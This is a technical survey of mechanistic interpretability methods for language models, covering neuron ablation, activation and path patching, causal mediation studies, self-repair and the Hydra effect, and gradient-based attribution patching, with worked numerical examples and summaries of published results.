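In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated smaller units, the individual values that an attention layer computes just before its output projection. They chose the units at random and measured how often the model still predicted the right token. Besides the usual methods, they tried "peak ablation", which replaces a unit's activation with its most common value. The table gives the percentage accuracy with half of the units ablated.

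| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| Most common activation | 44.5 | 51.3 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Resampled | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 |

Peak, mean and zero ablation gave similar results because most of these units have activations centred on zero. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, the ranking of the three methods changed with the share of units ablated, and at 90%, zero ablation did better than mean or peak ablation. Resampling did so badly in the two models above partly because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so their results are a poor guide to resampling from similar prompts. Neither comparison covers individual MLP neurons, whose activations are distributed differently.

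### Patching between paired prompts

Patching copies in the neuron's activation on a second prompt, chosen to differ from the first in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". Then run the corrupted prompt again with one activation copied from the clean run. If the outcome is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", the effect is usually expressed as

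(patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted),

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean outcome. The experiment therefore measures how much of the difference between two prompts a neuron can account for.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the results of patching depend heavily on the choice of prompts. For a model completing "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence identifies those that deal with the language. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts shows no effect, however much it contributes to each answer. The prompts also have to line up token for token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted text, excluded every pair whose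 versions had different numbers of tokens.

Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two tests can give different results. If an output requires both of two neurons, corrupting either one destroys the output, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either neuron is enough by itself, restoring one brings the output back, but corrupting only one has no effect. A sweep in one direction can therefore miss neurons that the other would find. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, supports patching in both directions, and zero ablation when no matched pair exists.

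Patching a neuron can restore a model's output even when an earlier component did an essential part of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron detects the combination and promotes "Prize". Copying only the neuron's activation from the clean run restores "Prize", because that activation already reflects the head's output.

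Some studies create the corrupted prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with substituted words. In GPT-2 Small, noise disrupted an early attention head so badly that the head appeared to harm a task it normally helps with. They recommend substituting words and measuring a logit difference, partly because measuring the probability of the right answer can miss components that lower that probability.

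### Path patching

Ordinary patching measures the total effect of changing an activation, while path patching measures only the effect that travels along chosen paths through the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching in a study of how GPT-2 Small solves the "Mary and John" task, known as indirect object identification.

Researchers can isolate a neuron's direct effect by running the original prompt with the neuron's activation changed and overwriting the output of every later layer with its value from the original run. Only the neuron's own contribution to the final sum then differs. If the normalisation scale is also held fixed, direct logit attribution gives the same result without this run.

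To isolate the indirect effect, an experimenter runs the later layers with the changed activation and stores their outputs, then computes the final sum from these outputs and the neuron's original contribution. The experimenter can also confine the change to the input of a single later neuron or attention head to measure the influence through that one connection.

Path patching can distinguish arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two such arrangements. In the first, component A affects the output only through a later component B. In the second, A also affects the output directly, and B amplifies or partly cancels that effect. Holding B at its original value removes A's effect in the first arrangement but not in the second.

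In *Interpretability in the Wild*, "direct effects" include changes that pass through MLP neurons, which count as indirect under the definitions used so far. This is because the paper's algorithm holds other attention heads at their original values but recomputes the MLP layers in between.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Take a two-layer network that computes

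f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times in this formula, once for each route to the output. Giving each occurrence its own copy of the input makes it possible to change some routes and not others. Researchers used this method to test a standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. Three claims about which routes supply the heads' inputs explained 64%, 49% and 53% of the heads' effect on the loss when tested separately, but 28% when tested together. Adding more routes to the combined account raised this to only 49%.

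### Causal mediation studies

Measuring the indirect effects of individual neurons in language models goes back to Vig and colleagues, who patched activations at the position of a profession such as "nurse". They tested five sizes of GPT-2 on 2,873 prompts made from 17 templates and 169 professions. Their "neurons" were entries of the representation vectors, including the embedding.

The effects were strongest in the embedding and the first layer, with a smaller rise in the middle layers. In GPT-2 Small, patching the top 4% of neurons together had as large an effect as patching all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the embedding and first layer. The embedding's importance is partly a result of the experiment's design, since replacing the embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word.

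Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to subject–verb agreement. A model completing "The key to the cabinets" should prefer "is" to "are". For a prompt u and a verb v, they measured the ratio

y(u, v) = p(wrong form of v | u) / p(correct form of v | u).

They then found the activation z_swap that a neuron z would have if the subject changed from singular to plural or the reverse. They put this value into the run on the original prompt and computed the natural indirect effect,

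NIE(z) = E[ y(u, v; z = z_swap) / y(u, v) − 1 ],

where E is the average over prompts and verbs. An NIE of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, while an NIE of 3 means that it made the ratio four times as large. As in the gender study, this is an indirect effect of the edit to the text, but a total effect of the neuron.

Finlayson and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet, with 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. Here too, a neuron is an entry of a representation vector. For each layer, they averaged the NIEs of the 5% of neurons with the highest NIE, about 38 of the 768 in GPT-2 Small. Averaging over all neurons gave the same pattern across layers, but with smaller values.

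In GPT-2, the effects kept growing towards the last layer when the verb immediately followed the subject. When other words came between them, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL behaved similarly, but in XLNet the effects approached zero in the final layer for every sentence structure. In larger GPT-2 models, the peaks were lower and more spread out across layers. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the effects were tiny, so the patterns come mainly from training.

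Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement. If the patched neurons are at the subject's position, the architecture accounts for at least part of the difference, because a last-layer neuron there can affect the verb only when the verb immediately follows the subject.

These studies established the approach, but researchers now rarely search for important neurons by patching them one at a time. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes a shift from patching to faster, gradient-based approximations. Arora and colleagues use these approximations to select MLP neurons, then check the selection by mean-ablating all the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb form almost perfectly. Patching remains common for larger components, though researchers save compute there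 too. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, for example, patched only every fifth layer and the second-to-last.

### The cost of testing every neuron

Llama2-7B has 32 MLP layers with 11,008 neurons each, so testing each neuron on one prompt takes 352,256 runs. The table leaves out the few runs that all neurons share, such as the original run and those that supply replacement values.

| Measurement on one prompt | Additional runs |
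|---|---|
| Direct effect of every neuron, by formula | 0 |
| Zero ablation, mean ablation or patching of every neuron | 352,256 |
| Resampling of every neuron, 15 draws each | 5,283,840 |
| Zero ablation of every neuron at each of 20 token positions | 7,045,120 |
| Zero ablation of every pair of neurons | about 62 billion |

If a run took 20 milliseconds, changing each neuron in turn would take about two hours for one prompt and more than 24 days for 300 prompts, the number that Finlayson and colleagues used for each structure. Changing a neuron affects nothing before it, so each run can start from the stored residual stream at that neuron's layer, which saves about half the computation on average. A graphics processor can also handle many altered runs in parallel. But the computation still grows with the number of neurons times the number of prompts, so researchers now mostly use gradient-based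 estimates, which score all neurons at once, for the initial search.

### What single-neuron tests miss

Testing every neuron individually can still miss effects that depend on several neurons. Suppose two neurons with activations a and b together raise a logit by min(1, a + b), and both activations are 1. Ablating either neuron leaves the logit unchanged, but ablating both lowers it by 1. Self-repair, in which later components offset an ablation, can also hide a neuron's importance.

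Vig and colleagues found that the effects of patching neurons one at a time in GPT-2 Small added up to 4.0, while patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. They concluded that the neurons reinforce one another.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure, because independent changes to a ratio of probabilities multiply. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, which is an effect of 3. On a single prompt, multiplication alone could turn separate effects that sum to 4.0 into a joint effect of at most e⁴ − 1, or about 54. For a sum of 2.9, the limit is about 17. These limits don't apply exactly to averages over prompts, but the gap in GPT-2 XL is so large that multiplication probably doesn't explain all of it.

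Interactions can also be invisible to single-site tests when one component feeds another. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain this geometrically. Suppose that component A has activation a, that a later component B simply copies it, so that b = a, and that both are 1 on the original prompt. Compare two possible models of the output:

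- Y = a + b
- Y = a + b + 5(a − 1)(b − a)

Setting a to 0 also makes b 0, and both formulas give 0. Setting only b to 0 leaves a at 1, and both formulas give 1. The two formulas agree whenever only one component is patched, whatever the replacement value. They differ when a is set to 0 while b is held at 1, where the first gives 1 and the second gives −4.

Kadu and colleagues looked for this kind of interaction between pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models. Real components don't follow such exact lines, so patching a single layer always revealed some of it. But in 171 of 185 runs, the mean square of the interaction term was more than ten times as large in the states reached by patching both layers as in those reached by patching one.

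They also propose testing directly whether B's measured effect still holds after A changes, by measuring the effect of patching B while A keeps its original value and again after changing A. On the "Mary and John" task, they tested an attention head that copies the right name into the prediction, along with an earlier head that influences it. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size. The result held in a replication on 24 new prompts, but Kadu and colleagues call it exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

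## How later layers pass on, transform and cancel a neuron's signal

A neuron's indirect effect depends on how later attention heads and neurons respond to what it adds to the residual stream. Many neurons seem to matter mainly through these responses. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) identified about 4,600 neurons, roughly 1% of a model's total, that were enough for the model to answer 80% of addition prompts correctly. Path patching then measured each neuron's direct effect. About 700 of the neurons accounted for 80% of the combined direct effect, and 84% of those with the largest direct effects were after layer 18.

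### Through attention heads

At each position n, an attention head copies information from the positions up to and including n. Let x_i be the normalised stream at position i. The head turns x_n into a query and each x_i into a key, and the dot product of the query with a key gives that position's score. Softmax converts the scores into weights A_i that add up to 1. The head then adds

Σ A_i·W_VO·x_i

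to the stream at position n, where the sum runs over the positions i and W_VO is a fixed matrix made from the head's weights. The vector W_VO·x_i is what the head copies from position i, and A_i determines how much of it.

A neuron that fires at position i changes what a later attention head copies from there. If the attention weights stay the same, the neuron's share of the copied vector is A_i·(a/s)·W_VO·w_out, where A_i is the head's attention weight on position i, a is the neuron's activation, s is the scale of the normalisation before the attention layer, W_VO is the head's combined value and output matrix, and w_out is the neuron's output vector. This share is proportional to the activation, but it points in a different direction from w_out and can promote quite different tokens.

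The neuron can also change where the head attends. Suppose a head at "that" divides its attention equally between "nurse" and one other token, and a neuron firing at "nurse" changes the key there so that its score rises by 1. The weight on "nurse" rises from 50% to 73%, and the head copies more of everything at "nurse", including information the neuron didn't contribute. A neuron that fires at "that" changes the query instead, which alters the scores of all positions. Because of the softmax, changes in attention weight aren't proportional to the neuron's activation. If the head already gave "nurse" 99% of its attention, the same increase in score would raise the weight only to about 99.6%.

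### Through later neurons

A neuron's influence on a later neuron at the same position depends on the dot products between its output vector and the later neuron's input vectors. In a plain MLP, the earlier neuron raises or lowers the later neuron's input, and whether this matters depends on how far that input is from the threshold.

A gated neuron can respond in more ways. In the earlier example, a gate input of 3 and an up input of 2 gave an activation of about 5.7. A neuron in an earlier layer can almost eliminate this activation by lowering the gate input to −1, increase it to 8.6 by raising the up input to 3, or reverse its sign by making the up input negative. Because the later neuron adds or subtracts its own output vector, the earlier neuron can strongly promote a token even if its output vector has a dot product of zero with that token's unembedding vector.

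### Context-sensitive neurons in the first layer

In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP layer comes after an attention layer, so even its neurons can respond to earlier text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out how some of them do so. Six of the first layer's twelve attention heads attend broadly to the preceding text, with weights that depend only weakly on which tokens it contains. The softmax in each head divides by a sum over all these tokens. This sum varies fairly little between ordinary texts, so Gibson measured it once, on a "calibration text", and treated it as a constant.

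With that simplification, the heads' combined output is close to a weighted sum with one term for each preceding token. The model's weights then show how much any token in the preceding text raises or lowers a given neuron's input. For example, neuron 704's input rises with tokens such as "favour", "centre", "BBC" and "£", and falls with "favor", "center", "mom" and "Texas", so the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Gibson found hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to properties of the surrounding text, including some that had not been active on the calibration text.

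Gibson calculated these responses at the word "the". Few words that can follow "the" are spelled differently in British and American English, so directly promoting British spellings would seldom help there. The neuron's signal would be more useful to later layers, which could combine it with evidence that a word like "colour" is coming. This role is a plausible guess, because Gibson studied what activates these neurons and not what they change downstream.

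### Second-order effects

The simplest indirect routes through attention use one later attention layer and then go straight to the output. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, call the sum over all such routes a neuron's second-order effect. Their evidence comes from the image half of CLIP rather than from a language model. CLIP places images and captions in a shared space, where a picture of a dog lies close to the text "A photo of a dog". Its image half is a transformer that splits a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra class token collects information from the patches, and a matrix P maps its final state into the shared space.

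For a neuron with activation a_i at position i, the second-order effect is

φ = Σ a_i·A_i·P·W_VO·w_out.

The sum runs over every position i and every head in every later attention layer. A_i is the head's attention weight from the class token to position i. Only a_i and A_i depend on the image. The rest, P·W_VO·w_out, is a direction in the shared space determined by the weights alone. In a language model, the unembedding would replace P. The formula uses the attention weights from the original run, so it covers changes in what the heads copy but not in where they attend. It also leaves out normalisation, which Gandelsman and colleagues treat separately.

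"Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP" rejects both of the usual measures. The direct effects of CLIP's MLP layers are nearly the same for every image, so they reveal little about what a neuron does. The other measure is the change in output when the neuron's activation is replaced with its average and all later layers respond. The paper calls this the indirect effect, though it is the total effect under the definitions used so far. The paper argues that this measure understates a neuron's role, because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers compensate for the loss of any one.

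Researchers compared the two measures by ablating all the neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model and testing how well it classified ImageNet pictures. Accuracy fell to 29.6% when they replaced each neuron's second-order effect with its average over about 5,000 images, but only to 52.3% when they replaced the activations themselves and let later layers respond. A single direction explained 48.2% of the variation in a neuron's second-order effect, against 11.0% for the other measure. Each neuron had a large second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images.

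The larger drop does not make the second-order effect a better guide to what happens when someone changes a neuron. In that test, the outputs of later MLP layers don't adjust to the change, so a layer that normally cancels part of the neurons' signal still produces the cancelling output after the signal is removed. The second-order effect describes part of what a neuron contributes in an ordinary run, while ordinary ablation shows the result of removing the neuron. The argument against direct effects also carries over poorly to language models, where some late neurons have strong and varied direct effects.

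### The "Texas" circuit

A well-documented chain of neurons comes from Arora and colleagues, who investigated whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has neurons for the intermediate step in questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this question, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, the intermediate step, and then from Texas to Austin.

They scored neurons with a gradient-based method called RelP and kept those whose contribution was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. This gave 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these, they chose by hand 23 neurons whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups. The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0.

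| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

The neurons for Dallas and the earlier of the two for Texas are in the first seven layers, and they feed into the neurons that promote "Austin" in the last two layers. The groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 for a different model, using learned features instead of neurons. Some labels fit the neurons' descriptions only loosely. The description of the "Dallas" neuron in layer 0 is mainly about Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron's description is "words ending in 'un'".

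An edge in this circuit represents one neuron's influence on another without any third neuron in between. The total influence of a Dallas neuron on an Austin neuron would include everything that passes through the Texas neurons, which would hide the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues therefore stop the gradient at every MLP layer between the two neurons, leaving only the influence that travels along the residual stream and through attention heads. They call this a direct effect, meaning an effect on another neuron rather than on the output. RelP also keeps the attention weights at their original values, so the edges, like CLIP's second-order effects, leave out changes in where heads attend.

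Restricting the edges produced better circuits for subject–verb agreement. With about 100,000 edges, the restricted circuits reproduced over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb form.

They then steered each group on the Dallas question by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capital of a different state. Steering a single neuron in the "say a capital" group changed many answers in a wider set of questions.

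The "Texas" result is good evidence for the intermediate step, because suppressing the group changed which state the model answered for but left the form of the answer intact. The "state" group's failure to change the answer is harder to interpret. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the model may not need it once it has retrieved Texas. Suppressing the group may also have changed the probabilities without changing the top prediction, the only outcome counted. These results come from one prompt and 23 hand-picked neurons out of 257, so they show that the groups can change the answer but not that they account for most of it.

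### A backup in the worked example

Redundant neurons could explain a failure like that of the "state" group, but later layers can also actively offset a change. This is self-repair. In the earlier worked example, the target logit was 0.5a + 3·ReLU(a − 1), and ablating the neuron lowered it from 4 to 0. Now add a backup neuron that contributes 2·ReLU(1 − a):

target logit = 0.5a + 3·ReLU(a − 1) + 2·ReLU(1 − a).

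At the original activation of 2, the backup contributes nothing and the logit is still 4. When a is set to zero, the backup contributes 2, so the logit falls only to 2. The total effect is now 2 instead of 4. The direct effect is still 1, because it depends only on the neuron's own contribution, but the indirect effect has fallen from 3 to 1. Someone who only ran the ablation would think the neuron was half as important as before, although its contribution in the original run is unchanged.

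The same total effect can arise without a backup. Suppose the later neuron is instead an eraser, which contributes −ReLU(a) and so always cancels part of the signal.

| Activation a | Logit without either | Logit with backup | Logit with eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (original) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fall from 2 to 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

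McGrath and colleagues use a similar pair of toy models and call the two patterns self-repair and erasure. Ablating the first neuron lowers the logit by 2 in both models. To distinguish them, one has to check the later neuron's activation in the original run, which is zero for the backup and 2 for the eraser, or try intermediate values for the first neuron. With the backup, turning the first neuron down to 1 lowers the logit by 3.5, more than turning it off completely.

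### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in their Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by resampling, then compared every later layer's direct effect on the top token's logit before and after the ablation.

*The Hydra Effect* found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would cause. The expected damage was at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's contribution and may also disrupt later layers. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers barely changed. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek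 myth that grew new heads when one was cut off.

In the intact model, the late MLP layers lowered the logit of the leading token. They lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the later attention and MLP layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention supplied more of this response when the ablated layer was earlier, but at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from MLP layers that suppressed the token less. At that layer, the size of the attention layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensation.

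### What repairs an attention head

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads, rather than whole layers, on ordinary training text, which is more varied than factual prompts. They used models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

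Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes self-repair more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the effect of ablating the head.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, with no response from any later head or neuron. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, which reduces the scale. If S is the original scale and S′ the scale after ablation, then for a head with nothing but the normalisation after it,

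change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect).

When S′ is smaller than S, the term (S/S′ − 1)·logit raises every positive logit. If S/S′ is 1.02, a logit gap of 10 between two tokens grows by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where it mattered most. The scale shrank on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, the change in scale offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values between 0% and 100% to get a usable average.

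Another part of the compensation comes from a few erasing neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head just before it and found that the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Most such neurons, at least in the smaller models, were already lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

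### Tests on individual neurons

The early studies mostly ablated layers or attention heads and examined how neurons compensated, so their figures don't establish how much later layers offset the loss of a single neuron. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have begun to test this.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found one or two MLP neurons, the "core", that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. They then changed the core's activation in steps, on a scale where +1 is each neuron's activation on the actual statement, −1 is its activation on the counterpart, and 0 is halfway between. At each step, they measured how much a set of other units, including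 MLP neurons and comparable directions in attention heads, contributed to the verdict.

Most units responded gradually to changes in the core's signal, whereas a true backup would contribute nothing new until that signal was weak enough and would then switch on. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had contributions that changed reliably with its signal. Straight lines fitted to three settings (+1, 0 and −1) predicted the contributions at two other settings with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. As the core's signal weakened, the contribution fell for 16 of the 68 units and rose for the other 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. In a typical counterweight, neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, the net contribution rose from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 once they had pushed the core's signal far enough in the opposite direction.

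Many of these units therefore already counteract the core before any intervention, and they counteract it less when it is weakened. The weights also partly predicted the strength of the response, which tended to be greater when the core's output vector aligned more closely with a unit's input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). Changes in the final scale explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, far less than for attention heads. This may be because reversing one neuron's signal doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector, as deleting a head's output does.

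The ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other tasks, token positions or units, because Ahmad and colleagues tested one task at one position and chose units whose output vectors promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood. Almost any smooth response looks linear over a short enough range, so the results are better evidence against a sudden switch than for an exactly linear response.

Their scale also exposes a problem with ordinary ablation. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement moves it past 2, so the signal is more strongly "false" than it is on the false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement moves it further from 6, which strengthens the existing "false" signal. The counterweights therefore respond to a reversed signal in the first case and an amplified one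 in the second.

Neurons can also compensate for one another simply by doing overlapping work. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in layers 2 to 14 of Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of removing neurons as the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when the two are identical. On random prompts ending in "an", removing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing.

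They then tested every subset of the six on 100 prompts, with nearly all other neurons in the same layers ablated.

| Neurons removed from the group | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layer 14 neuron and layer 5 neuron | 0.65 |
| Those two and the layer 12 neuron | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron is the strongest of the six, since keeping only that neuron reduced the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But removing it from the full group made almost no difference, which Shilov and colleagues call redundant voting. The neurons' combined votes may be more than enough to produce the prediction, in which case no neuron has to change its activation to make up for a missing one. Because they measured the effect on the predictions, their result doesn't show whether the activations of later neurons in the group also changed when earlier ones were removed.

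Some groups are less robust. In a group of neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing neuron 6134 in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that altering a handful of critical neurons crippled the models' language abilities, while masking 1,000 random neurons in the up projection, which supplies one of a gated neuron's two inputs, caused only moderate changes. However, tolerance of random damage is weak evidence that the models compensate for lost neurons, because most neurons do little on any given text.

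### A function or a by-product?

McGrath and colleagues point out that the ability to compensate for ablation looks like a waste of parameters, because nobody removes a model's layers in ordinary use. *Interpretability in the Wild*, which had already found backup heads in GPT-2 Small, suggested dropout as the cause, since switching off random parts of a network during training would favor redundancy. But the Chinchilla model showed the Hydra effect although it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

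Compensation may instead be a by-product of mechanisms that serve other purposes. The final normalisation is the clearest example, since it divides by the size of the residual stream regardless of what changed that size. Erasing neurons and counterweights also fit this explanation, because they are active in the intact model. They may normally keep the model from becoming overconfident, as entropy neurons do through a different mechanism, but this is a guess.

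The by-product view can also explain backup heads. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that the stream holds a draft of the prediction and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an early head fails to copy a name, the signal that a name is needed stays in the stream, and a later head that can copy names responds to it. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the usual name-copying heads receive, the backup heads began copying names too. They also found heads that contributed less when they added a head's own output to its input, as expected if that output includes a signal that the task is done. The idea doesn't explain every case, since the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that handle very basic tasks, such as induction heads.

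On balance, the evidence favours the by-product explanation. Ahmad and colleagues also applied their test to the heads in GPT-2 Small that *Interpretability in the Wild* had identified. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three could be components that stay silent until something fails, but no one has shown that training produces such components for that purpose.

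Whatever its origin, the mechanism matters to anyone who sets activations. A backup with a threshold offsets only large changes, while a counterweight also offsets part of a small change. Ahmad and colleagues did not test activations above the neuron's original value, but if the counterweight's response stays linear there, turning the neuron up would also strengthen the counterweight.

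## Estimating influence with gradients

Gradients can estimate the effect of patching every neuron in a model with two or three passes, whereas testing each neuron separately takes hundreds of thousands of runs. The estimates are accurate when later layers respond in proportion to the change, but can be badly wrong when they don't.

### Attribution patching

The gradient of an outcome Y with respect to an activation a, written ∂Y/∂a, is the rate at which Y changes for a small change in a, including the effects through all later layers. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, works backward from the output one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's local derivatives. A single pass back to the first layer computes ∂Y/∂a for every neuron at every token position.

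Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, used these gradients to approximate patching. The estimated total effect of changing an activation from a to a′ is

(a′ − a)·∂Y/∂a,

with the gradient taken in the original run. One forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass supply all the numbers for all neurons. Zero ablation doesn't even need the second prompt, because a′ is zero. The saving is largest for long texts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model.

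The formula assumes that Y changes at the same rate all the way from a to a′. In the earlier example, the target logit was 0.5a + 3·ReLU(a − 1). At a = 2 the gradient is 3.5, of which 0.5 comes from the direct route and 3 from the later neuron. Attribution patching therefore predicts that setting a to zero will lower the logit by 7. The actual fall is 4, because the later neuron switches off at a = 1 and the rate below that point is only 0.5. For a smaller change, from 2 to 1.5, the predicted fall of 1.75 is correct.

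The gradient can also underestimate an effect. If the run starts at a = 0 and a patch raises the activation to 2, the gradient is 0.5 and the predicted rise is 1, but the logit rises by 4. The gradient also doesn't account for a backup neuron that is inactive in the original run. With the backup from the previous section added, the predicted fall from the ablation is still 7, but the logit now falls by only 2.

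### Errors in real models

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with the effects measured by real patching for connections between components. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. For one connection with a very large estimate, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its value on the other prompt, much as in the worked example.

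Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why gradient-based estimates can be very low for important components. The first is saturation. When an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, the gradient for a key is close to zero, yet patching in a quite different key could still shift the head's attention to another token. The second is cancellation between the direct and indirect effects. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but a gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 11% gives an estimated total of about zero.

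Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Only the second change affects MLP neurons' scores. In Pythia-12B, it corrected the worst underestimates for neurons on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain. The benefit was smaller when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

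They recommend using the estimates as a first filter, then patching the neurons with the highest estimates. An overestimate leads to one unnecessary run, but a neuron with a very low estimate may never be tested, even if its effect is large. To limit that risk, they patch random subsets of the remaining neurons and calculate how large a missed effect could still be.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced where the error comes from. With δ = a′ − a, the true effect is

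δ·∂Y/∂a + ½δ²·∂²Y/∂a² + a remainder.

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. The second derivative, which describes how the gradient changes, depends on the whole network after the neuron. It was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function (r = 0.04), and a correction based on that curvature gave errors above 750%.

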